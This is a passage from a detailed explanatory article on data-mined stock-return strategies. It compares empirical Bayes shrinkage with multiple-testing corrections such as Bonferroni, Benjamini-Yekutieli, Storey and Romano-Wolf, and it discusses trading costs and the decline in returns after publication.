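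Tweedie's formula avoids this error but needs an accurate slope, which is hard to estimate in the tail of the histogram, where the best signals are and data are sparse. Robbins's formula for counts has the same problem. It estimates a driver's future claims using the number of drivers who had one more claim. For the driver with the most claims, that number is zero, so the formula gives an estimate of zero future claims. In practice, statisticians smooth the counts first.

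*Beyond Tweedie's Formula* shows that, for t-statistics, a bad fit increases the expected squared error by the average squared difference between the fitted and true slopes. A wiggly curve can follow the height of a histogram closely and still have the wrong slope. Because most signals are near the centre, the average error can also be small even when the errors are large for the few signals an investor would buy.

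In *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) object that a smoothed histogram may have a shape that no distribution of true effects could produce, in which case Tweedie's formula doesn't give a valid Bayesian estimate. Their objection doesn't apply to methods that start from a distribution of true effects, such as Chen and Dim's mixtures.

They also complain that empirical Bayes uses the same data twice, once to choose the distribution and again to estimate each effect. If the researcher then treats the fitted distribution as known, the margins of error are too narrow. This matters much more when there are few cases. Efron's approximation widens the interval for a baseball player two standard errors above average by about 60% when the distribution comes from only 17 other players, but by only about 0.1% when there are 10,000 independent cases and the same amount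 of shrinkage. Polson and colleagues accept that empirical Bayes comes close to a full Bayesian analysis when there are many groups with modest noise.

### Correlated signals

Much of the theory assumes that luck is independent across signals, but trading strategies overlap, so their luck is often correlated. Suppose every signal is null, but a common shock pushes half the t-statistics up and the other half down, so that each pair has a correlation of 0.1 or −0.1. If the shock is two standard deviations from zero, the variance of the t-statistics is 1.3 instead of 1. The normal formula then shrinks a t-statistic of 3 to 0.7, when the correct estimate is zero. A shock at least that large occurs about 5% of the time, and adding thousands more signals doesn't help because the same shock moves them too. The advantage of a large search therefore depends on how many independent sources of luck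 it contains, which can be far fewer than the number of signals.

A histogram can also be too wide for other reasons. Efron and Hastie describe scores for possible racial bias in pedestrian stops by 2,749 New York police officers. Luck alone should have given the scores a standard deviation of 1, but near the centre of the histogram it was about 1.4. They classed 125 officers as probably biased when they assumed a standard deviation of 1 for luck, but only four when they estimated it from the centre of the histogram. The extra width could have come from correlation, from differences between stops that the model didn't account for, or from many small real differences between officers.

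These explanations lead to very different amounts of shrinkage. A standard deviation of 1.4 means a variance of about 2, so a score of 3 shrinks to 1.5 if the extra spread is real and close to zero if it is luck. Estimating the spread due to luck from the centre of the histogram assumes that nearly all the cases there are null. That may be reasonable for police officers or genes, but in a family where most signals are real but weak, it would count those signals as noise.

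Chen and Dim partly address the problem by choosing signals for the past-return families that overlap less than those in an earlier study, because they expected this to improve their estimates.

### A change after the estimation period

Like the Reality Check, shrinkage corrects for luck in past data but not for a later change in the market. Suppose every strategy in a family truly earned 6% a year through 2003 and 1% from 2004 on. At the end of 2009, the previous 20 years contain 14 years at 6% and six at 1%, so the family's true average over that window is 4.5%. Perfect shrinkage would predict 4.5% for 2010, more than four times the true 1%, because it pulls each strategy's estimate toward a group average that is out of date.

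After 2004, Chen and Dim's forecasts were too high for equal-weighted accounting strategies. They blame the spread of information technology, and suggest that a researcher who understood what the internet would do to stock markets might have made much better forecasts than their formula. A shorter window would adapt faster, but make every t-statistic noisier.

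## An out-of-sample test on 136,000 stock strategies

Chen and Dim tested shrinkage and three corrections on the same trading strategies by checking what the strategies earned in the year after each estimate. The June 2025 version of their paper covers 136,192 strategies, up from 73,108 in the first draft of November 2023.

### Accounting ratios, past returns and ticker letters

Chen and Dim generated their strategies mechanically from three kinds of data.

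- **Accounting ratios.** Take 242 variables, nearly all from company accounts, and divide each one by any of the 65 that were positive for at least a quarter of companies in 1963. Do the same with the change in each variable since the previous year. Without duplicates, such as a ratio's own inverse, this gives 29,314 signals.
- **Past returns.** Pick any four of the last 20 quarters, and calculate the mean of a stock's returns in those quarters, their variance, or one of two measures of the shape of their distribution. With 22 simpler signals added, this gives 19,402.
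- **Ticker symbols.** Sort stocks into 20 groups by the first letter of their ticker symbols, buy two of the groups and sell short two others. Repeating this with the second, third and fourth letters gives 19,380 strategies.

For the first two kinds of data, each strategy buys the tenth of stocks with the highest values of the signal and sells short the tenth with the lowest. Every strategy comes in an equal-weighted and a value-weighted version, which brings the total to 136,192. The accounting strategies come from *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022).

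The ticker strategies act as a placebo, because nobody expects the letters of a ticker symbol to predict returns. Any profits a method finds among them are due to luck. The table shows the range of average annual returns in each family, excluding the highest and lowest 5% of strategies.

| Data | Equal-weighted | Value-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting ratios | −7.0% to 3.7% | −4.5% to 3.9% |
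| Past returns | −5.3% to 2.1% | −3.4% to 4.3% |
| Ticker symbols | −0.9% to 0.8% | −2.2% to 1.6% |

A strongly negative average is as useful as a positive one, because an investor can swap the stocks bought and the stocks sold short.

The choice of data still involved some hindsight. By 2023, financial economists knew that accounting ratios and past returns had predicted stock returns, and that ticker letters had not. Chen and Dim respond that an investor in 1983 could have learned this from the t-statistics alone. The ticker strategies' t-statistics looked like what luck alone would produce, while those of the equal-weighted accounting and past-return strategies were much more spread out. This addresses the objection for the three kinds of data they tried, though someone in 1983 might have tried others.

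### What the top strategies earned

Each year, Chen and Dim used the previous 20 years of returns to predict every strategy's Sharpe ratio by shrinkage. They reversed any strategy with a negative predicted return, put equal amounts into the top 1% and held them for a year. They also ranked the strategies on their raw Sharpe ratios, with no correction for luck. The table gives the results for 1983 to 2020, before trading costs, with two portfolios of published strategies for comparison.

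| Portfolio | Mean return per year | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, shrinkage | 5.70% | 1.46 |
| Top 1%, raw | 5.72% | 1.45 |
| Top 5%, shrinkage | 4.03% | 1.34 |
| Top 5%, raw | 3.72% | 1.25 |
| Top 10%, shrinkage | 2.77% | 1.16 |
| Top 10%, raw | 2.61% | 1.10 |
| 203 published strategies | 5.88% | 2.03 |
| 82 strategies published before 2004 | 5.23% | 1.55 |

The top 1% earned almost as much as the published strategies. The gap of 0.18 percentage points could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of the top 1%'s mean return is about 0.6 points. The published strategies have a much higher Sharpe ratio because their combined return was less volatile, with a standard deviation of about 2.9% a year against 3.9%. But many of their discoverers had already seen much of the 1983–2020 data when they chose their signals, whereas the mined portfolio used only earlier returns. The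 strategies published before 2004 benefit less from this hindsight, and their Sharpe ratio is close to that of the mined portfolio.

How well mining compares with published research also depends on the measure used to rank strategies. The November 2023 draft ranked them by predicted return instead of predicted Sharpe ratio, and its portfolio earned 8.9% a year, compared with 5.8% for published strategies.

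Shrinkage hardly improved the choice of strategies. The raw ranking did just as well for the top 1% and only slightly worse for the wider portfolios. This fits Chen and Dim's theorem that the two rankings agree when the top strategies have equal noise and come from similar families. The top 1% was very uniform, with equal-weighted accounting strategies making up 91.0% of it and equal-weighted past-return strategies 8.6%. Value-weighted strategies made up 0.4%, and ticker strategies made up roughly 0%.

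The 38,760 useless ticker strategies did no harm to the raw ranking because few of them were likely to rank highly by luck. If their t-statistics were normally distributed, only two or three would be more than 4 from zero, and thousands of accounting strategies were also candidates for the top places. If most of the pool had been ticker strategies, the raw ranking would still have produced a top 1%, but most of it could have been worthless.

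Shrinkage helped much more in predicting the size of returns. From 1983 to 2004, the equal-weighted accounting strategies with the lowest past returns had measured returns of about −11% a year. They then returned −8%, almost exactly what shrinkage predicted. For value-weighted accounting strategies, shrinkage reduced extreme measured returns of about −8% and +9% to predictions of −3% and +2%. Some groups of ticker strategies had measured returns of up to 4%, and shrinkage correctly predicted returns near zero. Chen and Dim report similar accuracy across all the groups until 2004, after which the predictions for equal-weighted accounting strategies were much too high.

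### The twenty best strategies of 1993

Chen and Dim list the 20 strategies with the highest predicted Sharpe ratios in 1993. The first one sold short companies whose net interest payments had risen most relative to their equity. Its predicted Sharpe ratio was 1.56, and over the next ten years it achieved 1.32. All 20 strategies made money over those years.

However, their Sharpe ratios averaged only about 0.86, while the predictions averaged 1.34. The shrunken estimates were therefore too high even before 2004, at least for the strategies that looked best. Ten years of returns on 20 similar strategies is a small sample, so bad luck may explain part of the shortfall.

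The 20 strategies were so similar that they amounted to only a handful of separate discoveries. Of the 15 based on accounting data, 14 used debt, interest or total liabilities. All five past-return strategies used the return from 17 quarters earlier, alone or with other quarters.

Even a Bonferroni correction, which requires a t-statistic of 5.1 for 136,000 tests, would have kept every strategy on the list. The lowest predicted Sharpe ratio, 1.24, corresponds to a t-statistic of about 5.5 over 20 years, and the raw figure was higher because shrinkage had already removed some luck. Strict corrections miss strategies further down the ranking, which are weaker but much more numerous.

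### Five good groups and four hurdles

To compare the corrections, Chen and Dim divided each of the six families into 20 groups every year, this time by t-statistic over the previous 20 years. They calculated the hurdle each correction would set for the family and recorded each group's return the following year. They then averaged the hurdles, t-statistics and returns over the years from 1983 to 2020.

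Five of the 120 groups had an average return of at least 3% a year in either direction. Negative returns count because an investor could have reversed the strategy. The table shows how many of the five had an average t-statistic beyond the average hurdle.

| Correction | Recommended for finance by | Good groups kept |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Yekutieli, 1% | Harvey and colleagues | 1 of 5 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli, 5% | | 2 of 5 |
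| Romano-Wolf, both limits at 5% | Chordia, Goyal and Saretto | 3 of 5 |
| Storey, 10% | Barras, Scaillet and Wermers | 4 of 5 |

In an earlier draft, the only group that Benjamini-Yekutieli kept at 1% was the equal-weighted accounting strategies with the most negative t-statistics, which returned −6% a year. Storey's procedure missed a group of past-return strategies that earned about 3% a year. Chen and Dim think it missed them because the t-statistics in the past-return families have a long tail on only one side, while Storey's procedure sets the same hurdle on both sides.

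The test counts strongly against Benjamini-Yekutieli at 1%, which excluded four of the five groups that earned at least 3%. Chen and Dim conclude that the methods popular in finance would miss "the majority of signals with notable out-of-sample performance". They include Romano-Wolf among these methods, but the evidence against it is much weaker, since it kept three of the five groups.

Their conclusion could still be right if "notable" includes smaller returns. The earlier draft counted roughly ten groups of accounting strategies with statistically significant returns that Benjamini-Yekutieli would miss at 1%, so other groups clearly had real but lower returns. Romano-Wolf may have missed most of those. Storey's score might also fall if smaller returns counted as notable, and the ranking of the corrections could depend on the cutoff.

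The number of good groups a method keeps also doesn't show how many bad ones it keeps. A hurdle of zero would keep all five good groups, along with every bad one. Chen and Dim judge that Storey's procedure separated the groups with high returns from those with low returns, which matters more than keeping four of the five.

### Group averages can hide what passes

The comparison counts a whole group of roughly 1,000 to 1,500 strategies as kept or missed, depending on its average t-statistic, but a hurdle applies to each strategy separately. Suppose again that the t-statistics of 29,314 strategies follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2. The most extreme twentieth on one side then has an average t-statistic of about 4.1, and Benjamini-Yekutieli at 1% also sets a hurdle of about 4.1. A tiny change in either number would switch the group from kept to missed, even though about 40%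 of its strategies pass the hurdle either way.

Averaging over the years causes a similar problem. A group could easily pass its hurdle in the 1980s, miss it in the 2010s and count as missed overall, even though it earned most of its return in the years when it passed. Some of the hurdles in the average also don't come from the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure. When no strategy in a family passes the procedure in a given year, Chen and Dim set the hurdle one point above the family's largest t-statistic so that they can include that year in the average.

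Five groups is a very small sample. Neighbouring groups in the same family tend to do well or badly together, so the difference between keeping two and keeping three could easily be luck. Choosing the five for their high out-of-sample returns also reintroduces a little selection bias. If a group's annual return has a standard deviation of 5%, its 38-year average has a standard error of about 0.8%. A group with a true return of zero would almost never average 3%, but one with a true return of 2.5% often would.

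A more direct test would simulate one investor for each correction, each year holding only the strategies that passed it. The investors' returns and Sharpe ratios would show how much each correction reduces performance, including in years when no strategy passes.

Despite these problems, the comparison helps distinguish false discovery rate control from one strict version of it. Storey's procedure and Benjamini-Yekutieli both control the false discovery rate, and they had the best and worst results. Relaxing the limit for Benjamini-Yekutieli from 1% to 5% added only one group. Switching from that to Storey at 10% added two more, mostly because the constant in Storey's formula is much smaller.

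### Evidence on the Bonferroni correction

Chen and Dim's comparison doesn't include Bonferroni, but results from Chen and colleagues provide some evidence about it. Each June, they sorted the accounting strategies into fifths by average return over the previous 30 years, then measured the return over the next year. The table shows five of the ten groups, with the signs reversed where past returns were negative.

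| Group of accounting strategies | Average t-statistic | Past return per year | Next year's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weighted, lowest fifth, reversed | 4.2 | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| Equal-weighted, second-lowest fifth, reversed | 2.5 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Equal-weighted, highest fifth | 1.5 | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Value-weighted, lowest fifth, reversed | 2.1 | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Value-weighted, highest fifth | 1.4 | 3.3% | 1.3% |

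For 29,314 strategies, the Bonferroni hurdle is a t-statistic of 4.8. Even in the best of these groups, the average strategy falls short of it, although the group went on to earn 5.9% a year. Many individual strategies in that group must still have passed. Two of the other groups have average t-statistics too low to pass even a single uncorrected test, yet both kept earning money.

Chen and colleagues also looked for the accounting variables that had worked best between 1963 and 1980. They averaged the t-statistics for each numerator over all 65 denominators and listed the top 20 combinations of numerator and weighting. The list included growth in total assets. Buying stocks of companies with slow asset growth and selling short those with fast asset growth earned about 0.86% a month in those years, with an average t-statistic of 4.0. In 2004, economists published a closely related finding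 about company investment.

Someone who applied Bonferroni in 1980 would have rejected typical versions of 19 of the 20 combinations, because only one had an average t-statistic above 4.8. Yet from 1981 to 2004, each of the 20 earned at least 59% of its earlier return, and on average their returns didn't fall.

It is a little suspicious that returns did not decline at all. Chen and colleagues picked the 20 strategies for their high t-statistics, so data mining bias should have caused some fall. The years after 1980 may have been unusually good for these strategies. Still, luck would have to explain why all 20 kept working.

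### Mined signals against published ones

Chen and colleagues tested whether experts find better signals than data mining does. They matched each of about 200 published predictors with every accounting strategy that had a t-statistic more than 2.0 from zero over the years the original paper studied. They scaled all the strategies to earn 1% a month in those years and then compared their returns afterwards.

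In the June 2024 version of the study, the published predictors went on to earn 0.53% a month and the mined ones 0.51%, so peer review made almost no difference to later returns. Both groups lost about half their return, through some mixture of luck in the original data and later changes in the market.

The hurdle of 2.0 was not adjusted for the 29,000 tests. About 6,000 strategies passed it in each search, while luck alone would have produced about 1,300. By the reasoning behind the Benjamini-Hochberg formula, at most about 22% of those that passed should have been null on average. A researcher who kept everything beyond 2.0 would have kept many null strategies, but far more real ones.

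Chen and colleagues then tried a much lower hurdle, accepting every accounting strategy with a t-statistic above 0.5. The later returns of these strategies were still about three quarters as large as those of the published predictors. At that level, the test does little more than determine which side of each strategy the investor buys.

They also mined 3,160 strategies built from ticker letters. The strategies that cleared a t-statistic hurdle of 2.0 later earned about zero, and keeping only the top 5% of t-statistics didn't help. The choice of data to search therefore mattered much more than the height of the hurdle. Yet Bonferroni sets a lower hurdle for the useless ticker strategies (about 4.3) than for the accounting strategies (about 4.8).

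The thousands of mined strategies overlap too much to count as thousands of separate discoveries, but they aren't copies of a few strategies. Among accounting strategies that often had t-statistics above 2.0, more than 80% of pairwise correlations were between -0.25 and 0.25. Chen and colleagues needed about 70 common patterns to account for 80% of the variation in the equal-weighted returns. The first pattern alone accounted for 24%, so the strategies shared a large part of their risk.

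Chen and Dim's accounting results don't independently support these findings, because the two studies use the same strategies and Andrew Chen worked on both. In 2017, Xuemin Yan and Lingling Zheng mined about 18,000 accounting ratios and also found substantial out-of-sample returns. They took some of their formulas from the finance literature, so knowledge of which ratios had worked could have influenced the search. Chen and colleagues used only simple ratios and changes to avoid this problem. They got similar results with Yan and Zheng's data in earlier drafts. Benjamin Marrow and Stefan Nagel's 2024 working paper, *Real-Time Discovery and Tracking of Return-Based Anomalies*, is related but concentrates on past returns.

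### Whether theory earns a lower hurdle

Harvey and colleagues argue that theory-based factors should have a lower hurdle because theory limits the number of signals a researcher can try. If they are right, signals backed by a good theory should hold up better in new data.

Chen and colleagues read the papers behind 199 published predictors and classified their explanations. The papers attribute 36 of the predictors to risk, meaning that investors earn a higher return for holding riskier stocks. They attribute 117 to mispricing, meaning that investors make mistakes, and take no clear position on the other 46. Risk explanations are usually the closest to the formal theory that economists recommend as protection against data mining.

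The risk-based predictors lost about 71% of their returns after the original sample period, compared with 42% for the rest. The gap of 29 percentage points has a standard error of about 15, so it is weak evidence that risk-based theory makes a signal less reliable. The evidence is much stronger against the idea that such theory protects a signal from decline, since Chen and colleagues firmly rejected the hypothesis that the risk-based returns had not fallen.

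Backing a predictor with a mathematical model didn't help either. Only 25 predictors had one, and those with more elaborate models had lower later returns. Just six of the 25 had models fitted to real data, so this pattern could easily be luck.

These results cover papers published between 1973 and 2016, and theorists may do better in future. But a researcher who gave risk-based signals an easier test during those years would have gained little by it.

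## Whether investors could have earned the missed returns

The returns in Chen and Dim's tests are calculated as if an investor could trade any stock at its recorded price and borrow shares for free. If nobody could have earned these returns in practice, investors lost nothing when a correction rejected the strategies.

A rejected strategy might be called a winner because its true average return was above zero at the time, because that return lasted, or because an investor could have collected it after costs. Multiple-testing corrections address only whether the true average return was above zero at the time. They compare a t-statistic with what luck could produce, without accounting for trading costs or later changes in the market.

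### The decline after 2004

Chen and Dim's top 1% of strategies earned 8.17% a year from 1983 to 2005 but 2.03% a year from then until 2020. The top 5% and top 10% also earned most of their returns before 2004, and returns on published strategies declined similarly.

The decline came later for the very best strategies. Chen and Dim list the 20 strategies with the highest predicted Sharpe ratios at three dates. The table compares the average prediction with the average result.

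| List from | Predicted Sharpe ratio | Achieved | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1.34 | 0.86 | Next ten |
| 2003 | 1.42 | 0.89 | 2004–2013 |
| 2013 | 1.18 | 0.19 | 2014–2020 |

Six of the 20 strategies on the 2013 list lost money, and a stricter correction would not have excluded them. The lowest prediction on the list corresponds to a t-statistic of about 5.0, and the raw figures were higher, so nearly all 20 would have passed the Bonferroni hurdle of 5.1.

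Shrinkage did no better at predicting the change. After 2004 it still predicted returns as extreme as −9% a year for some equal-weighted accounting strategies, because its 20-year window included years when most investors had to request company accounts by post. Its forecasts for past-return and value-weighted accounting strategies moved towards zero, because their t-statistics for 1985–2004 were already much closer to what luck alone would produce.

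### Cheaper information or published research

Tarun Chordia, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam and Qing Tong argued in 2014 that better technology and heavier trading had made returns less predictable. If computers can process every company's accounts within seconds, prices should adjust before a strategy that trades once a month or once a year can profit.

Investors may also have learned about the signals from academic journals. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 published predictors, which earned an average of 0.58% a month in their original samples. Returns were 26% lower than that between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

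The 26% fall is an upper estimate of the effect of luck in the original data. Some traders probably read the working papers early, which would make luck's share smaller. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further fall of 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the published results.

Other changes after publication fit this explanation. Trading volume rose in the stocks used in the strategies, and short sellers concentrated more on the ones to be sold. Each predictor's returns also became more correlated with those of other published predictors and less correlated with those of predictors not yet published. We would expect this if the same investors had started trading on all the published predictors.

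Chen and Dim doubt that publication was the main cause. Their top 10% contains 12,610 strategies, few of which could have appeared in journals. The best strategies in 1993 used mortgage debt, interest expense and depreciation, while academics were writing about book-to-market ratios, momentum and sales growth. If investors learned mainly from journals, the unpublished strategies should have kept working.

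That argument is weaker than it looks, because an unpublished strategy can hold much the same stocks as a published one. Fast-growing companies often borrow to expand, so investors who short companies with fast asset growth also reduce the returns from shorting companies with growing debt. McLean and Pontiff's estimate also holds after controlling for the calendar month, which separates the effect of publication from changes that affect all predictors at once. The internet alone would not explain why returns fell more for predictors that had already been published.

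Both causes probably contributed. Chen and Velikov (2023), in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, found that published strategies kept about 44% of their original returns across all years after publication, but only 28% in those after 2005. Neither cause implies that the signals were false, because investors can only trade away a return that existed.

Some returns may have come from the fall in interest rates over about 40 years from the early 1980s, which is unlikely to happen again. Falling rates raised the value of stocks whose dividends lie far in the future. van Binsbergen, Ma and Schwert (2022), in *The Factor Multiverse*, tried to remove this effect from the returns of 153 published strategies. They matched each side of a strategy with government bonds whose payments were equally far off, and subtracted the difference in the bonds' returns. Of the 77 strategies that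 were significant before the adjustment, 14 no longer were, and seven others became significant.

A significance test can't detect this problem because the windfall arrived in small amounts over hundreds of months and so looks like a steady average return. However, van Binsbergen and colleagues found that the post-publication decline came mainly from the part of the return that interest rates don't explain.

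### Small stocks and the cost of trading them

Equal-weighted accounting strategies dominate Chen and Dim's top 1%. These strategies put as much money into a tiny company as into one of the largest, so they depend heavily on stocks that are expensive to trade and that a large fund can't buy in quantity.

Much of the trading cost comes from the bid-ask spread, the gap between the price at which investors can buy a stock and the lower price at which they can sell it. Replacing one holding with another costs about one full spread, half on the sale and half on the purchase. In 2014 the average spread on stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange was 0.16%, but investors following published strategies would have paid an average spread of 0.67%.

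Chen and Velikov estimated these costs for 204 published strategies, mostly from records of individual trades. They also tried up to 21 cheaper versions of each strategy, which traded less often, avoided stocks with wide spreads, or kept a stock until its signal had clearly weakened. For each strategy, they chose the version with the best return after costs in the original sample. The table shows average returns per month.

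| | Before costs | After costs | After costs, cheaper version | After costs, cheaper value-weighted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 0.68% | −0.07% | 0.44% | 0.35% |
| After publication | 0.28% | −0.01% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| After publication and after 2005 | 0.19% | −0.05% | 0.04% | −0.02% |

The strategies, as academics designed them, lost money after trading costs even in their original sample periods. With careful trading, they would have earned about 5.3% a year in those periods, and the value-weighted versions about 4.2%. So small stocks and trading costs don't account for all of the earlier returns, although these figures benefit from hindsight about both the signals and the cheapest way to trade them.

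After 2005, only 0.04% a month was left. The figures also omit the effect of large orders on prices and the fees for borrowing shares. Chen and Velikov put those fees at roughly 0.1% to 0.2% a month, which alone would more than cancel the remaining return.

These costs allow a rough estimate of what Chen and Dim's top 1% of mined strategies would have earned after trading costs. The cheaper versions of the published strategies earned 0.24 percentage points a month less after costs than the originals did before costs, and 0.15 points less after 2005. If the mined strategies lost the same amounts, their return would fall from 8.2% to about 5.3% a year before 2005, and from 2.0% to about 0.2% afterwards. Borrowing fees would take another one or two points a year. An investor who ignored these strategies because of a strict correction would therefore have missed worthwhile returns in the 1980s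 and 1990s, but probably none in the 2010s. The mined strategies could easily cost more to trade than the published ones, because nearly all of them are equal-weighted.

Investors could not have avoided the problem by insisting on stronger evidence either. Chen and Velikov sorted the published strategies into four equal groups by their original Sharpe ratios after costs. From weakest to strongest, the groups later earned 0.08%, 0.00%, 0.01% and 0.11% a month. McLean and Pontiff found that predictors with higher original t-statistics lost more of their returns. Part of that loss occurs because lucky results usually don't repeat, but one would hardly expect this pattern if passing a stricter test protected a strategy from decline.

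Shrinkage recovers many weak signals in older data, but the returns it forecasts for recent years are similarly low. Using returns after publication, after 2005 and after costs, Chen and Velikov found that only 14 of the 204 strategies had t-statistics above 2 in absolute value, when luck alone would produce about 10. Their model therefore shrinks a typical strategy's measured Sharpe ratio about 80% of the way to the group average. Even a strategy better than 90% of the others has an estimated return of only about 0.13% a month.

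Combining signals helped a great deal before 2006. Chen and Velikov combined 58 predictors published by 2005, using four methods and leaving out the smallest fifth of companies. From 1985 to 2005, the versions with lower trading costs earned 1.8% to 1.9% a month after costs. From 2006 to 2020, the best of them earned 0.21% a month. The recent figures are imprecise, with standard errors of about 0.35 percentage points, so a moderate profit remains possible. The early figures are too high because researchers found many of the predictors by studying those same years.

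Large investors may pay less than the average spread. In 2015, Andrea Frazzini, Ronen Israel and Tobias Moskowitz used one institution's trades to argue that some well-known strategies were quite profitable after costs. For 1998 to 2013, they estimated that buying small companies and selling large ones earned 0.54% a month after costs, and buying companies with high book values relative to their share prices earned 0.29%. Chen and Velikov's method gives 0.48% and 0.49% for the same years, so the two sets of costs are compatible. The researchers disagree mostly because they chose different years. From 2006 to 2020, both strategies lost money even before costs.

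A skilled institution might still profit from a small portfolio by waiting for good prices. Joachim Freyberger, Andreas Neuhierl and Michael Weber built a more flexible model that earned 2.1% a month after costs between 1991 and 2014, if it could trade the smallest stocks. But about 15 of those 24 years came before 2006, when such profits were much easier to find.

Chen and Velikov attribute about 15% of the average published return, before costs, to publication bias, 40% to trading costs, and the remaining 45% to returns that investors have since traded away. If that is roughly right, even a perfect correction for luck would remove only the smallest part of the gap between the published return and what an investor can expect today.

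### How many separate bets

A list of thousands of missed strategies may contain only a few ideas. On Chen and Dim's 2003 list, 19 of the top 20 strategies used debt, interest or liabilities. The other sold short companies that had issued a lot of new stock. Nearly all 20 were versions of a bet against companies raising money.

Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, measures how much strategies overlap by calculating an effective number of them. The formula squares the number of strategies and divides by the sum of the squared entries in their correlation matrix. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 strategies count as about four. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, they count as about 91, and adding more strategies at that correlation cannot raise the effective number above 100.

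Overlap makes the number of missed discoveries misleading, but it doesn't reduce the missed return. If a correction rejects 1,000 copies of a strategy that earns 3% a year, an investor misses 3% a year, the same as if it had rejected 1,000 unrelated strategies that each earn 3%. The unrelated strategies would be far more valuable, though, because their fluctuations would largely cancel out and investors could put much more money into them.

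Published predictors are quite diverse. McLean and Pontiff report an average correlation of only 0.033 between their strategies. In *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2023), Chen and Zimmermann needed 60 common patterns to account for 90% of the variation in about 200 published strategies. They think this is partly because journal referees demand something new. A computer ranking of strategies by past performance doesn't favor novelty, which is probably why Chen and Dim's lists are so repetitive.

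### Lenient selection that failed

Lenient corrections can also pick strategies that later lose money. *Technical trading revisited* (Bajgrowicz and Scaillet, 2012) tested the 7,846 trading rules that Sullivan and colleagues had used, on daily prices of the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 1897 to 2011. It chose rules with the false discovery rate method that Scaillet had helped apply to mutual funds.

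The procedure was meant to keep false discoveries to 10% of the rules that appeared to beat the risk-free interest rate. Each month, Bajgrowicz and Scaillet selected rules using the previous month's prices, combined their buy and sell signals into one portfolio, and held it for the next month. They did the same with Romano and Wolf's stricter method, which limits the chance of even one false discovery. The table shows annual Sharpe ratios before costs.

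| Years | Lenient, month of selection | Lenient, next month | Strict, next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1897–1914 | 3.41 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 1915–1938 | 4.62 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 1939–1962 | 4.77 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 1962–1986 | 5.34 | −0.31 | 0.14 |
| 1987–1996 | 4.52 | −0.34 | No rules selected |
| 1997–2011 | 4.55 | −0.74 | 0.07 |

The lenient portfolio performed very well in the month of selection, but its later returns were below the risk-free rate in all three periods after 1962. In the first three periods, small trading costs would have eliminated its later gains. A cost of 0.30% to 0.35% per trade was enough before 1915, and 0.05% or less was enough from 1915 to 1962, when actual costs were much higher. The strict method did better in four of the five periods in which it selected any rules, mostly because it avoided losses by selecting none in a typical month.

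Lenient selection failed here. If 90% of the selected rules had been good and stayed good, the portfolio should have made money the next month. Either far more than 10% of the selected rules were lucky, or the good rules stopped working within weeks. On average, fewer than 5% of the rules remained in the portfolio after the next monthly selection.

But one month of prices is very little evidence. A strategy with an expected t-statistic of 3 after 20 years has one of only 0.2 after one month, so almost any ranking based on a single month will mostly reflect luck. Bajgrowicz and Scaillet got similar results when they updated the rules every six months, but six months of prices would raise the expected t-statistic only to about 0.5. All the rules also trade the same index, so one strong rally can make hundreds of them look good at once. Bajgrowicz and Scaillet argue that the rules fall into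 groups that behave independently, and their simulations support the method. Still, Chen and Dim's setting, with 20 years of returns on thousands of stocks, is much more favourable to lenient selection.

Costs can also change which rules are best. From 1939 to 1962, the best rule before costs used a two-day average of prices. With a cost of 0.125% per trade, the best rule used averages of trading volume over 75 and 250 days. An investor who selects strategies before subtracting costs may therefore discard those that would have stayed profitable after costs.

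Many exchange-traded funds, which investors can buy and sell like stocks, follow an index designed using past data, so their returns after launch show how such strategies perform with real money. Bailey and López de Prado (2021), in *Finance Is Not Excused*, report that the strategies behind US funds launched from 1993 to 2014 averaged excess returns of about 5% a year in backtests (simulations on past data) and about 0% after launch. They attribute the drop to designers trying many versions and keeping the best one.

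That explanation is convincing for the funds, because a good backtest helps to sell a fund and any luck in the backtest is unlikely to continue after launch. Funds may also open after a fashionable part of the market has already boomed. But the comparison is little help in deciding how strict a correction should be, since nothing suggests that the designers used one. It does show that trusting raw backtests is risky, and either shrinkage or a modest hurdle would reduce that risk.

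Bailey and López de Prado think false discoveries also explain most of the disappointing results from published predictors, but the timing makes that less likely. In Chen and Zimmermann's data, 74% of the average return remained in the first three years after the original samples ended. The standard error is about 10 percentage points, so luck could account for almost half of the original return but is very unlikely to account for most of it.

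A study can also produce false out-of-sample profits if it uses information that investors didn't have at the time. Nikolopoulos suggests running the entire research process on artificial, unpredictable prices and rejecting the process if it still finds profits in the later data. Chen and Dim's study passed a similar check based on ticker symbols, but that check can't show whether a strategy used a company's accounts before investors could read them.

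## The dispute over how many published stock-return findings are false

Harvey and colleagues concluded from their list of 316 factors that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false." Chen later argued, using some of the same estimates, that most published predictors of stock returns are likely real. The two sides disagree more about what "false" means and how to treat the many unpublished tests than about the data.

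### The case that most are false

Harvey and colleagues worried partly because researchers were finding factors so quickly. Counting only published successes, they found about one new factor a year from 1980 to 1991, five a year until 2003 and 18 a year after that. They thought their proposed hurdle of 3.0 might be too low, because they had included few working papers and finance journals seldom publish replications, which could expose lucky results.

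The claim about false findings comes from counting how many of 296 published factors, all of which had passed the conventional significance threshold, failed a stricter one.

| Correction | Factors that failed | Share of the 296 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, 5% | 158 | 53% |
| Holm, 5% | 142 | 48% |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli, 1% | 132 | 45% |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli, 5% | 80 | 27% |

"… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns" described the factors that failed its corrections as false discoveries. Bonferroni was the only correction that more than half of the factors failed. Among the famous factors, value (buying stocks that are cheap relative to the company's accounts) and momentum (buying stocks that have recently done well) passed every correction, but size (buying small companies) passed none.

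### Replications that give small companies less weight

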